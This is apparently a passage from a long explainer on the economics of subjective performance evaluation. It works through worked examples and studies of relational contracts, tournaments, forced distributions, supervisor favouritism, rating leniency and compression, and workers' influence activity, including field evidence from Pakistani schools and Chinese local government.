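If the worker loses money only after a poor result, the loss must be $6,667 to deter shirking, because shirking raises the risk of a poor result by 30 percentage points. The expected loss for a worker who works hard is $667. If the worker loses the same amount after either a poor or a fair result, that amount can fall to $5,000, but a worker who works hard now loses it 40 per cent of the time, so the expected loss triples to $2,000. A fair result is weak evidence of shirking, so punishing it mostly wastes money by penalizing hard workers for bad luck.

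Georgiadis shows that when the worker has no information of his own, the same reasoning holds for any number of grades. The best contract punishes only the worst grade and pays everyone else the same, however good their work was. This compression occurs even if the evaluator doesn't mind giving bad news.

In MacLeod's model, discrimination against a worker lowers both his pay and his performance. A study that compares the pay of people who perform equally well will then miss part of the harm, because it treats the lower performance as a separate reason for lower pay.

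### Ending the relationship

In Levin's 2003 article, the risk of losing the relationship takes the place of open conflict. Suppose the job in the two-outcome example produces a gain of $4,000 a year after covering the worker's effort and outside pay, all of which goes to the firm. Subtracting the $1,000 expected loss leaves $3,000 a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, these future gains are worth $30,000 to the firm.

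After a bad report, the firm and the worker could roll a die in front of each other and part for good if it shows a six. A one-in-six chance of losing $30,000 costs the firm $5,000 on average, the same as the bonus, so the firm gains nothing by lying to avoid paying it. A worker who always makes the effort has a bad result one year in five, so the relationship lasts 30 years on average.

When the relationship does end, nobody has cheated, and the firm knows that the worker made the effort. It would gain by ignoring the die and keeping him, and he would lose nothing by agreeing, but if they did so, the firm could lie about his performance without consequence. Levin's earlier answer to renegotiation, which let a cheated worker stay on better terms, doesn't work here because giving the worker more after a bad report would reward him for bad results.

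MacLeod concluded that the best contract uses a bonus rather than the threat of dismissal. Fuchs found that in an open-ended relationship, a constant wage with a threat of dismissal can work equally well. The wage gives the worker the whole gain from the job, so the firm loses nothing by dismissing him and has no reason to lie about his performance. In the example, a one-in-six risk of dismissal after a bad year gives him the same incentive as the $5,000 bonus.

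### Waiting to give the verdict

Levin's contract pays for honesty every year. Fuchs, whose article appeared in its final form in 2007, showed that the firm can do better by reviewing several years at once and keeping the worker uninformed until the end. The firm punishes him only if every year in the period was bad. Leaving out interest, the example gives these figures:

| Years in the review | Chance that all are bad despite effort | Value destroyed if they are | Expected loss | Share of the job's gain |
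|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $5,000 | $1,000 | 25% |
| 2 | 4% | $25,000 | $1,000 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | $125,000 | $1,000 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | $9.8 billion | $1,000 | 2.5% |

In a two-year review, shirking in the first year raises the chance of two bad results from 4 to 12 per cent. If the worker loses $25,000 after two bad results, shirking adds $2,000 to his expected loss, which equals what he saves by shirking. The same threat makes him work in the second year, so the firm and the worker bear the expected loss once instead of twice.

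Fuchs proved that when the parties do not discount the future, the best contract for a job of fixed length cannot include any informative feedback to the worker. A worker who heard that the first year had gone well would know he was safe and would stop working.

Ending an ordinary job cannot destroy $9.8 billion. If the parties can lose only their relationship, a two-year review is feasible at a discount rate of 10 per cent, with a 79 per cent chance of dismissal after two bad years. A three-year review would require a discount rate below about 2.8 per cent. As people become more patient, reviews can be longer and the share lost shrinks towards zero.

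Employers do give feedback, however. Zábojník cites a 1989 survey in which 53 per cent of respondents named it among the three main purposes of appraisals, while 69 per cent named setting salaries. In his model, giving feedback can give the firm a reason to appraise honestly. A worker's effort produces more if he is able, and he learns about his ability from his boss. If she understates his work in the first year, she saves on his pay, but he concludes that he has little talent and works less hard in the second year. With the right contract terms, the two effects balance, and she tells the truth without having to destroy any value.

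This requires a verifiable metric for the second year's pay. If the metric is worthless, the evaluator can still be honest, but her evaluations give the worker no incentive. Even if the metric is useful, its weight in the second year has to be higher or lower than would otherwise be best. The argument is also weak for jobs in which ability hardly affects what effort achieves. Zábojník's example is janitorial work.

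### A five-dollar temptation

The firm that rolls the die is honest only because it earns exactly the same whether it lies or tells the truth. Suppose that just before reporting, it privately learns that the relationship is worth $30 more than it thought. A one-in-six chance of losing the relationship now costs $5 more than the bonus, so the firm pays the bonus even if the result was bad. If the relationship is worth $30 less, the firm withholds the bonus even if the result was good. Once the worker realises that his pay depends on the firm's private news rather than his work, he stops making an effort.

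Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024) prove in *Robust relational contracts with subjective performance evaluation* that this problem affects all the earlier solutions. If it is certain in advance when the worker will make an effort, no contract of this kind can both survive such shocks and produce any effort, however small the shocks are. They give the example of an employer whose choice depends on whether she has a pen and chequebook handy.

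The result of the work can't settle the matter, because the firm already knows that the worker made the effort and learns nothing new about him or the future from a bad result. The constant wage has the same weakness, since the firm must be exactly indifferent about dismissing him. Giving the money to charity also has this weakness if the employer privately likes the charity slightly more or less than the worker supposes.

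A slight preference for telling the truth would settle the employer's choice in the right way, and one might argue that most people have it. Bhaskar and colleagues answer that she might instead prefer to reward anyone she believes has worked, and in these models she always believes the worker has. Their argument also requires the shocks to persist a little from one period to the next. If each shock disappeared immediately, the parties could decide on the bonus now and delay payment until the employer no longer had private information about its cost to her.

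The proposed solution has the worker shirk occasionally. At the end of the period, he says whether he made the effort, and the firm reports the result at the same time. Because he sometimes shirks, the firm can use the result to guess what he will say. If he shirks one year in ten, he has worked in 95 per cent of the years with good results but only 75 per cent of those with bad ones.

The contract also sets a penalty that depends on both reports. The firm keeps a little of the worker's wage, but a small further risk of ending the relationship costs it twice as much, so its net loss equals his. With penalties that follow their formulas, each side might lose these amounts:

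| Firm's report | Worker says he worked | Worker says he shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $68 | $180 |
| Bad | $88 | $0 |

After a good result, telling the truth costs the firm $74 on average and lying costs $83. After a bad result, telling the truth costs $66 and lying costs $96. Honesty now saves the firm at least $9, so a $5 shock doesn't change its report. The worker also does better by telling the truth. If the shocks are small enough, both the shirking and the added penalties can be made as small as one likes.

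Fuchs had considered a similar exchange of reports and found that it did not improve on his one-period contract. This is compatible with the finding of Bhaskar and colleagues, because he was looking for a more valuable contract, while they wanted one that small shocks could not break. Fuchs did find an improvement when the worker sometimes makes an excessive effort that guarantees success, since a firm that falsely reports failure might then be caught. In his example, this raises the value of the relationship from 2.5 to 3.33, out of a possible 3.75.

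If a contract depends on workers shirking at random, everyday life can supply the randomness. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest the example of a worker who makes less effort in a week when he is unexpectedly busy at home. The worker need not shirk at all if he has his own impression of the result, as in the example of conflict above, because the parties can compare impressions instead.

The repair also makes long reviews more realistic. In Fuchs's version, the worker passes if even one year was good, so someone who shirked for ten years would still pass more than 99 per cent of the time, which is why the punishment has to be so enormous. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target that the worker will probably reach if he works throughout and probably miss if he never works. The bonus can then be close to the cost of his effort, much like an ordinary sales bonus. They also see a use for the self-evaluations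 that many firms ask for, as long as neither side knows the other's report when making its own.

### Paying out the same total

A firm with two workers, each in the same job as before, can also avoid the loss by committing to pay $10,000 every year to the one it judges better, choosing at random if they tie. The firm pays $10,000 whatever it reports, so it saves nothing by understating either worker's performance.

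If both work, each wins half the time. A worker who shirks wins only 30 per cent of the time, so effort raises his expected prize by $2,000, which equals the cost of that effort. Under the separate bonuses, each worker expected $4,000 and the parties lost another $1,000. Now each expects $5,000 and nobody destroys anything, so the firm can reduce each salary by $1,000.

Economists call a contest of this kind a *tournament*. Most early research on tournaments assumed that a court could check the output, and Fuchs credits Malcomson with noticing, in a 1984 article, the advantage tournaments have when a court cannot check it. The same logic applies to a *bonus pool*, which Madhav Rajan and Stefan Reichelstein later analysed. The firm must pay out the whole pool but can choose how to divide it. The Pakistani school chain's fixed set of raises also had this property.

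The prize also gives workers a reason to sabotage each other. A worker who could ensure his colleague got a bad result would win 90 per cent of the time instead of 50. That is worth $4,000 to him, twice what his own effort earns. He could even do no work and still win 70 per cent of the time if his colleague's result was bad.

The workers could also agree to shirk. Each would still win half the time and would save $2,000 in effort. Fuchs adds that the firm could collude with one worker against the other, for instance by promising him the prize in return for a share of it. Even without a secret deal, the firm's indifference about who wins looks as fragile as its indifference between paying a bonus and paying a charity. If it slightly fears losing one worker to a competitor, it may give him the prize regardless of the work.

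The method fails with a single worker, because fixing the total also fixes that worker's pay. Small teams have a milder version of the problem. Zábojník studies the *forced distribution*, in which a firm commits in advance to how many people will get each rating, as General Electric did with its "vitality curve". This fixes the wage bill, so the boss gains nothing by rating people low. But if two colleagues are both excellent and the firm must rate one below the other, they learn less about their abilities from the ratings. In a large workforce, the fixed shares can come close to the real spread of ability, and little information is lost. In a small one, Zábojník finds the commitment worthwhile only if the verifiable metric is poor.

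### Leaving the rating to someone else

Fuchs suggests hiring a supervisor on a fixed wage to rate the worker and decide his pay. She doesn't keep the bonus if she withholds it, so she has no financial reason to lie. This works even with one worker, but the firm has to pay her wage, and either side might bribe her. The firm can also put pressure on her, as the US Department of Defense reportedly did with its supervisors.

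*Middle Managers and Performance Evaluations* (2023) models another problem, which arises when the manager cares only about making the worker try hard because she doesn't pay the wages herself. The firm can't tie her pay to the ratings she gives, because she would then choose the ones that paid her most. Left to herself, she uses only the ratings that bring the worker the highest and the lowest pay. A form with five grades therefore achieves no more for the firm than a form with two.

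Colleagues may know more about the work than any manager. *Relational Contracts with Subjective Peer Evaluations* (Joyee Deb, Jin Li and Arijit Mukherjee, 2015) studies how a firm can use their opinions. If the person reporting on the work does not also do it, the firm can combine these reports with public signs of performance and get the ideal effort, even in a single period. If colleagues both work and rate each other, the firm can no longer separate a worker's incentive to make an effort from his incentive to report honestly on a colleague. The firm may then do better to ignore some of what they report, even when it contains real information about effort.

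## Leniency, compressed ratings and favouritism

Even a supervisor with no financial reason to lie may rate workers inaccurately, because she dislikes giving bad news or likes some workers more than others. *Leniency* means rating workers too high, and *compression* means rating them too much alike. *Favouritism* means rating workers partly on how much she likes them.

Suppose three workers deserve ratings of 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and the firm pays a bonus of $1,000 a point. A lenient supervisor gives them 3, 4 and 5. If the firm knows this, it can cut everyone's salary by $1,000 and pay what it intended. A worker who improves by a point still earns $1,000 more, so the incentive is unchanged.

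A supervisor who compresses ratings might give the same workers 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A worker whose performance improves by a full point then earns only $500 more. The firm can restore the incentive by paying $2,000 a point and lowering salaries to match.

Favouritism is harder to undo. If the supervisor likes the weakest worker and rates the three workers 3, 3 and 4, two of them look equally good to the firm, and it cannot tell which rating to correct. The favourite may still work hard, because better work would raise his rating further. But when workers take the job, they do not know whether the supervisor will like them, so they want higher pay to compensate for the risk. The firm may also promote the wrong person.

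Even uniform leniency hides differences between workers near the top of the scale. If the three workers had deserved 3, 4 and 5, the lenient supervisor could only have given them 4, 5 and 5, and subtracting the extra point from each rating would not separate the best two.

### Why favouritism grows with the bonus

Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, model a supervisor who cares about a worker's pay as well as her own. In a simplified version, she reports the value of his output, and he gets a share β (beta) of that figure as a bonus. Each dollar she adds to the report raises his pay by β, which pleases her more the more she likes him. But each additional dollar of exaggeration also costs her more than the last, in guilt or in the risk of being caught. She therefore reports

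true signal + *k*β,

where *k* measures how much she likes him relative to how costly she finds it to misreport. For a worker she dislikes, *k* is negative.

Suppose she values an extra dollar of his pay at 20 cents, and misreporting by *x* dollars costs her *x*²/100,000, so *k* is $10,000. If the worker's share is 50 per cent, a dollar of exaggeration is worth 10 cents to her. She exaggerates by $5,000, the point at which another dollar would cost her 10 cents, and his bonus is $2,500 too high. If his share is 80 per cent, she exaggerates by $8,000 and his bonus is $6,400 too high.

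To find the best share, suppose that producing *x* dollars of output costs the worker *x*²/20,000 in effort, so he produces $10,000 × β. The supervisor is equally likely to like or dislike him by the amount above. He also wants extra salary in proportion to the variance of his pay, which comes to $469 if his bonus might be $2,500 too high or too low.

| Worker's share | Error in the report | Error in the bonus | Output minus effort | Extra salary for ordinary luck | Extra salary for favouritism | Net gain |
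|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | ±$2,500 | ±$625 | $2,188 | $78 | $29 | $2,080 |
| 50% | ±$5,000 | ±$2,500 | $3,750 | $313 | $469 | $2,969 |
| 80% | ±$8,000 | ±$6,400 | $4,800 | $800 | $3,072 | $928 |

Without favouritism, the best share would be 80 per cent and the net gain $4,000. Favouritism lowers the best share to 50 per cent. If the supervisor misreported by $5,000 regardless of the size of the bonus, the best share would be about 62 per cent. The firm sets the share lower, at 50 per cent, because a larger bonus also makes her reports less accurate.

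Prendergast and Topel cite psychological research in which supervisors distorted ratings more when money depended on them. They also mention a 1987 study of Navy supervisors, who chose the rating most likely to bring the result they wanted.

### Charging the supervisor

In the full model, a supervisor who misreports pays the firm a fine. The firm also observes the work, and the fine grows with the gap between her report and its own observation. The firm gains in a second way, because a supervisor who enjoys having power over other people's pay will accept a lower salary. At a 50 per cent share, the $5,000 misreport brings the firm a fine of $250 and leaves the supervisor $250 better off. The total of $500 is more than the $469 the worker wants for bearing the risk.

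If the firm can set the fine freely and the workers' risk is the only cost, Prendergast and Topel find that the best bonus is the same as without favouritism. In the example, the firm would make the fine 4.8 times as heavy and return to the 80 per cent share, and the supervisor would misreport by only about $1,700. Favouritism weakens incentives when something prevents the firm from doing this. A supervisor who dislikes risk, for instance, may need a lot of extra pay to accept a fine that depends partly on the firm's own errors.

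The model counts a supervisor's pleasure in favouring or harming people as a gain, even when it comes from prejudice. Workers in the model suffer no expected loss because higher pay compensates them in advance. This requires them to know the odds of being favoured or harmed when they take the job and to have other job options, which are strong assumptions for people who face prejudice from many employers.

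The fine also causes compression, but for a different reason than in MacLeod's model of private evaluation. A supervisor who will be fined for disagreeing with management reports her best guess of what management saw. If half of the variation in what she observes is her own error, she reports a worker who seems $10,000 better than expected as only $5,000 better. Correcting for this compression can make favouritism much worse. To keep the worker's real share at 50 per cent, the firm has to pay him 100 per cent of any reported difference. If the fine stays the same, she then misreports by $10,000 instead of $5,000, and the error in his bonus rises from $2,500 to $10,000.

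When favouritism is harmful, the firm gives the supervisor's opinion less weight than its accuracy deserves and relies more on facts she cannot alter, such as years of service. Prendergast and Topel call this bureaucracy. They describe an economics department that gives little weight to senior colleagues' opinions of the research and grants tenure to anyone with six articles in refereed journals, including one in a top-five journal. Such rules were allegedly a response to earlier favouritism.

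In the theory, a known average bias also has different effects from an uncertain one. If every supervisor underrated women by the same known amount, the firm could add that amount back. It could not do this reliably if the only ratings were "good" and "bad", because the bias would change how many women got each rating. If some supervisors are sexist and others are not, women's pay becomes riskier than men's. Where favouritism is harmful, the firm should then rely less on supervisors' opinions when setting women's pay. Prendergast and Topel cite Claudia Goldin's finding that women tend to work in occupations with more objective measures, though there could be many other reasons for that.

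### High ratings and good managers

Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, in *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, compared personnel records from six large American and European companies. Typically, more than 95 per cent of ratings fell on three values at the upper end of the scale. At the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker, 81 per cent of ratings for white-collar workers were a 3 out of 5. At an American service company, 82 per cent of managers' ratings were a 4 or a 5.

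Even so, people with higher ratings had higher pay and larger bonuses, won more promotions and were less likely to leave. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because firms use ratings to decide pay and promotions, so even arbitrary ratings would predict both. Workers' ratings were also correlated from one year to the next, usually above 0.6, which could reflect lasting skill or continued favouritism from a supervisor.

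Average ratings rose with experience in some of the companies studied and fell in others. Frederiksen and colleagues therefore recommend treating a rating as a worker's rank among people with similar experience and education. On this view, a firm may be misled if it compares a new employee's 4 with a veteran's, because the same rating can correspond to a different rank in each group.

A manager can be lenient without wishing to be generous. In *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, Golman and Bhatia assume that managers want to be accurate but mind underrating a worker more than overrating him. Suppose a rating one point too low bothers a manager three times as much as a rating one point too high. If she thinks a worker deserves either a 3 or a 4, she will give him a 4 even when she considers a 3 twice as likely, but she will give him a 3 if she is sure he deserves it. This leniency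 depends on how much the manager knows about each worker, so the firm can't remove it by subtracting the same amount from every rating.

A generous rating may also be correct. *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* (Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange, 2017) uses about 85,000 yearly ratings of 14,000 workers at a Scandinavian service company from 2004 to 2014. Supervisors gave 91 per cent of workers a 3 or a 4 out of 5. The average worker had more than three supervisors over the period, so the study could compare how different supervisors rated the same person.

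46 per cent of ratings were a 4 or a 5. Moving from a supervisor stricter than 90 per cent of the others to one more generous than 90 per cent raised a worker's chance of such a rating by 37 percentage points. A single year under the generous supervisor was worth 6 to 12 per cent of a year's salary in later earnings according to the paper's summary, or 8 to 16 per cent according to its text.

Frederiksen and colleagues explain how a firm could tell leniency from good management. If a supervisor is merely lenient and the firm knows it, the firm can set pay to cancel the effect. If the firm doesn't know, the supervisor's workers earn more but produce no more. If the supervisor is a better manager, her workers should both earn more and produce more.

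At this company, teams under generous raters did better on measures such as branch rankings, and workers' client portfolios grew faster. The generous raters earned more, and their workers were more satisfied and less likely to quit. Frederiksen and colleagues conclude that most of the difference in ratings came from real differences in managers' ability, which the firm partly knew about.

However, the company did not assign supervisors at random. A prosperous branch could produce good results, high ratings and high pay whoever ran it. Comparing workers within the same branch or office function roughly halved the link between a generous supervisor and higher earnings. The objective measures also covered only some workers and a few years.

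### Favouritism at a bank and in schools

Ratings that look arbitrary can discredit a whole pay system. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) studied one such case, a scorecard scheme at Global Financial Services, an international retail bank. According to a summary by the accounting professor James R. Martin, supervisors ignored some of the scorecard's measures, used factors that were not on it, and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

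Some of these changes may have been sensible corrections, which the theory of discretionary weights recommends. But that theory would also suggest giving more weight to the non-financial measures that best predicted financial results, and supervisors did not do this. An employee who saw the criteria change after the work was done would have had trouble telling a correction from a favour.

*Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers* (Brown, 2026) uses the trial of teachers' pay in Pakistan to test whether bias grows with the stakes. Managers rated teachers in all the schools, but the ratings set raises in only some of them and served only as feedback in the rest. The study covered about 2,000 teachers in 150 schools and took account of pupils' progress, attendance and videos of lessons.

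When ratings were only feedback, men and women with similar performance got ratings that would have earned them almost equal raises, but when ratings determined pay, women's raises were 20 to 24 per cent lower than men's. Yet in a survey, these managers gave more progressive answers about women and work than the average respondent in OECD countries.

The result depends on measuring raises in money, as the percentage raise multiplied by the teacher's salary. When raises were measured in percentages, the stakes had no statistically significant effect on the gender gap. Brown infers that managers favoured men who already had higher salaries, not men in general. The dollar raises are also too large to match the salaries and percentages that the paper reports, so its exact figures may not be reliable.

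Brown then asked 240 principals of other schools to rank imaginary teachers. They gave higher scores to teachers whose spouse did not work, whether the teacher was a man or a woman, but only if the ranking would affect pay. Among married teachers in Pakistan, 74 per cent of women have a working spouse, compared with 20 per cent of men. Managers may therefore have been favouring families with one income.

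In the simplified model, *k* would then measure a worker's apparent need instead of the supervisor's affection. Brown did not know which teachers in the trial had working spouses, so this explanation remains plausible. A woman gets a smaller raise for the same work whatever the motive.

### Forcing supervisors to differentiate

A forced distribution sets a quota for each grade, so supervisors cannot rate everyone highly. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers whose bonuses depended on the ratings. Workers produced 6 to 12 per cent more when supervisors had to give different grades than when they could rate freely. The benefit was less clear among people who had already experienced free rating.

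The benefit of a forced distribution also depended on workers being unable to harm each other. Loberg, Nueesch and Foege (2021) describe the version in which workers could do so, where the forced distribution led to sabotage and performance fell. Pull and Glökler (2020) likewise warn in a field study that forced distributions might make employees less cooperative. The method therefore looks best for people who work separately, though such jobs often already have usable metrics.

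A forced distribution can also create errors if teams really differ in performance. Suppose that in teams of ten, eight people in a well-run team deserve a high rating but only four in a badly run one do. If the firm requires six high ratings in each, two good workers in the first team miss out and two weaker ones in the second get high ratings they haven't earned. The Scandinavian evidence suggests that such differences are common enough to matter, and Frederiksen and colleagues warn that forced scales could interfere with good management.

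A forced distribution does not prevent favouritism, because a supervisor can still choose who gets the high ratings. The Pakistani schools had one, and regional offices spot-checked the scores, but women's raises still fell behind men's when money was at stake.

### Committees and additional raters

In a *calibration committee*, supervisors compare their ratings before finalising them. A strict supervisor can learn that others would rate the same work higher, and a supervisor with a favourite may have to defend the rating. There is little evidence that these committees work. The Scandinavian company held occasional meetings to calibrate ratings, but supervisors still differed widely in how they rated. Frederiksen and colleagues did not test the meetings' effect, so the differences might have been larger without them.

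A committee also needs information of its own. If only the supervisor has seen the work, her colleagues can tell that her average rating is high, but not whether her team is good. They may also be reluctant to overrule her. Prendergast and Topel cite a survey of grievance procedures at 128 firms, almost half of which never overturned a supervisor's decision during the period studied.

Using several raters gives each one less power over the worker's pay. In the simplified model with a 50 per cent share, suppose four supervisors each determine a quarter of the rating, and each bears the same cost of misreporting as before. A dollar of exaggeration by one supervisor now adds only 12.5 cents to the bonus, so each misreports by $1,250 instead of $5,000. The combined report is typically off by about $625 if their likes and dislikes are unrelated, because their errors partly cancel out, but by the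 full $1,250 if all four have the same favourites.

Prendergast and Topel warn that other supervisors' opinions may be biased too. Additional raters must also know the work, which is one reason to ask colleagues. *Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* (Grieder and Schuhmacher, 2025) notes that organisations increasingly use colleagues' evaluations to set pay, though colleagues who compete for the same bonus pool have a reason to mark each other down.

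Another remedy is to have the existing supervisor watch more closely. Brown randomly chose some teachers for more frequent observation, which increased classroom visits by about half over three months. Managers' beliefs about these teachers became more accurate, and in schools where the rating determined pay, the gender gap in raises shrank by more than half. Brown attributes this to managers using their discretion to help people they consider deserving mainly when they are unsure how good the work was. On this account, better information reduces favouritism even if managers' preferences stay the same.

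### Using a biased rating

A biased rating can still be worth using. In the simplified example, the firm ties less pay to performance because of the supervisor's favouritism, but it still gains $2,969 by using her reports. A flat salary would bring no extra effort and no gain.

A study summarised by the American Accounting Association found that supervisors at a company with a forced distribution of ratings gave higher ratings to people they had worked with for longer, and lower ones to people much older or younger than themselves. The ratings still predicted later promotions and performance. The higher ratings for people supervisors had known longer may not be pure favouritism, because those supervisors had seen more of their work.

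How much a firm should use a biased rating depends on the decision. A firm could set pay mostly by metrics or seniority and use supervisors' opinions to give feedback and match people to jobs. Prendergast and Topel cite a traditional rule of thumb among managers to keep appraisals separate from merit pay for this reason. The schools that used ratings only for feedback fit this advice, since men and women there got nearly equal ratings for similar work.

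The separation may be hard to maintain, because moving someone to a different job often changes their pay, now or later. A firm that has collected honest opinions for other purposes will also be tempted to use them when it sets bonuses. Once supervisors realise this, they have the same reason as before to help their favourites.

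## Working to please the evaluator

Favouritism starts with the supervisor's feelings, which workers can try to shape. *Influence activity* is effort that goes into improving the evaluator's opinion instead of into what the organisation values. The economist Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988). In another article that year, he and John Roberts distinguished two forms of it. *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both from Chinese local government.

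One way to please an evaluator is with favours and flattery. A junior official might make the boss's tea, collect his children from school or even bribe him. The other way is to shift real work toward whatever the evaluator sees or cares about. The official might spend an afternoon on a project the boss started instead of helping villagers to claim benefits.

Shifted work is harder to condemn, because the organisation gets something from it. If an hour with the villagers is worth $50 and an hour on the boss's project is worth $20, the organisation loses $30 for each hour the official switches to the project, compared with $50 for each hour spent making tea. But shifted work may do more damage in total, since it looks like diligence and officials don't have to hide it.

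Workers can therefore game a subjective evaluation much as they game a metric, by neglecting whatever the boss never asks about. The evaluator may notice and mark them down, but unlike a formula, an evaluator can also be swayed by flattery.

Workers can influence an evaluator most easily when they know who will decide and what that person likes, and when the evaluator sees only part of their work. It is harder when several people with different tastes have a say, or when customers or colleagues can contradict a flattering account. Few workers will try to please a boss whose rating has no consequences. One remedy in Milgrom's work is to give managers less discretion over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. For example, if seniority decides who gets the best holiday dates, employees can't get them by charming the manager.

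### Yes men

Canice Prendergast's 1993 article *A Theory of Yes Men* shows why an evaluator who dislikes flattery and wants only the truth can still get a distorted report.

A firm hires a worker to find something out, but it cannot check her answer against the facts before it has to pay her. It can only compare her report with what her boss already thinks. Paying her for agreement rewards investigation, because someone who investigates will agree with a well-informed boss more often than someone who guesses. But it also pays her to predict the boss's opinion rather than to find the truth. If she has no idea what the boss thinks, her best prediction is whatever her own evidence suggests, but if she has a hint, she will base her report partly on that.

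Suppose a new product is equally likely to succeed or fail. A market study costs the worker $600 in effort and gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The boss's hunch is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent.

A worker who guesses will agree with the boss half the time, so doing the study raises her chance of agreement by 12 percentage points. A $5,000 bonus for agreement is then just enough to make her do the study.

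If the boss mentions his hunch over lunch, the worker can skip the study, repeat the hunch and collect the $5,000. The firm then makes the right decision 70 per cent of the time, instead of the 80 per cent it would have achieved with an honest study. The boss also becomes too confident. When an honest study agrees with his hunch, the hunch is right 90 per cent of the time, so he may think he is 90 per cent sure when the worker has only repeated what he said.

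A vague hint can do the same damage. If the worker can guess the boss's view correctly 75 per cent of the time, she will follow her guess even when a study contradicts it, so she has no reason to do the study. If her guess is right only 55 per cent of the time, the study raises her chance of agreeing with the boss by only 7 percentage points, so the firm would have to raise the bonus to about $8,600 to get the study done.

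In Prendergast's model, the opinions are quantities, such as an estimate of a project's value, and the worker shades her report toward the boss's estimate without completely abandoning her evidence. The boss can't undo the shading because he doesn't know exactly what she thought his estimate was.

A firm may therefore do better with weak incentives or none. On a flat salary, the worker gains nothing by agreeing with the evaluator, which protects the honesty of her report. If she is interested enough to make a quick check that is right 75 per cent of the time, the firm learns more from her than from a yes man on a large bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder was paid a flat fee for a different reason, to protect unmeasured work.

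The firm could also collect the worker's report before the boss says anything. This works for a single question, but people who have worked together for years can often predict each other's opinions. A long relationship makes a promised bonus believable, but it also gives the worker time to learn what the boss wants to hear.

### Two supervisors, one rating

Influence activity is hard to study because people hide it, and because a worker who is nice to the boss may have no ulterior motive. De Janvry and colleagues addressed this by changing which workers had a reason to please which bosses.

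China's "3+1 Supports" programme sends college graduates to work as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships on two-year contracts. Most want a permanent government job afterwards and need a good evaluation to get one. Each graduate has two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, who both assign tasks. Normally the graduate knows from the start which of the two will write the evaluation.

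In September 2017 the researchers, working with two provincial governments, randomly chose one of two supervisors as the evaluator for each of 3,785 graduates. They told two-thirds of the graduates who the evaluator was. They told the rest that they would choose at the end of the evaluation period, with each supervisor equally likely to be chosen. They didn't tell the supervisors in either group who the evaluator was. In June 2018 both supervisors rated the graduate from 1 to 7, although only the evaluator's rating counted. Up to five colleagues also gave anonymous ratings, which did not count.

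The evaluator was chosen at random, so the two supervisors should have given the same ratings on average. But when the graduates knew which supervisor was the evaluator, he rated them 0.31 points (about a quarter of a standard deviation) higher than the other supervisor did. When they did not know, there was no reliable difference.

The comparison between the two groups shows what this did to the work:

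| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator's identity | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 5.23 |
| Colleagues placing the graduate in the top tenth | +7.7 points | 71% |
| Colleagues recommending a permanent job | +3.5 points | 87% |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.05 | 5.19 |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 5.11 |
| Monthly pay | +49 yuan | 2,104 yuan |

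All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in the evaluator's rating. The improvement in colleagues' ratings is about as large as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Colleagues were clearly lenient, since they put 71 per cent of the graduates in the top tenth, but they had no obvious reason to favour one group over the other.

The pay figures do not depend on anyone's opinion of the graduate. Basic pay is fixed, so the extra 49 yuan came from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. Nurses whose evaluator was hidden earned about 116 yuan more a month, equivalent to nearly six extra night shifts, though this estimate is imprecise and covers only 193 nurses.

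### Why uncertainty helped

De Janvry and colleagues explain the result with a model of how a graduate divides her time. Some work, such as helping villagers or preparing documents for the whole office, pleases both supervisors. Other work pleases only the supervisor who assigned it, and flattery pleases only the person who receives it. If each supervisor is equally likely to be the evaluator, effort aimed at one of them is worth half as much to her as when she knew that supervisor would evaluate her, but work that pleases both is worth the same. The law firm committee that kept its weights secret relied on a similar uncertainty.

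Suppose she works 36 hours a week. An hour of shared work adds 2.5 points to both supervisors' ratings, while an hour on one supervisor's own tasks, or on flattering him, adds 1 point to his rating alone. She tires of each activity as she does more of it, at a rate of one-twelfth of a point for each additional hour. The best way for her to divide the week is then:

| | Shared work | One supervisor's tasks | Flattery | Useful hours | Evaluator's rating | Other supervisor's rating |
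|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator known | 24 | 6 | 6 | 30 | 72 | 60 |
| Evaluator hidden | 28 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 74 | 74 |

When she doesn't know which supervisor is the evaluator, she divides the last 8 hours evenly between them. The evaluator loses some personal attention but gains from the shared work, so his rating hardly changes, while the other supervisor's rises a lot. The experiment found the same pattern. If supervisors cared less about shared work, the evaluator's rating could fall even though the organisation was better off.

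There is good evidence that the graduates shifted real work toward the evaluator's priorities. Those who knew the evaluator's identity were 7 percentage points more likely to say that their most important task came from him, and they improved more in the areas he valued. Neither pattern appeared when his identity was hidden. The supervisors reported no difference in how many tasks they had assigned, which suggests that the graduates were choosing what to emphasise.

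The evidence of favours and flattery is only indirect. Graduates who knew their evaluator were 3 points more likely to call their relationship with their supervisors the hardest part of the job, and slightly less likely to say that hard work pays off. In a 2021 draft, de Janvry and colleagues concluded that favours and flattery were both common, but they take no firm position on this in the published article.

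Some apparent favouritism may also result from the worker's own efforts. Evaluators rated graduates from their own home county 0.19 points higher, but only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them. An evaluator who preferred people from home would have favoured them whether or not they knew. De Janvry and colleagues infer that the shared background mainly made it easier for graduates to win the evaluator over.

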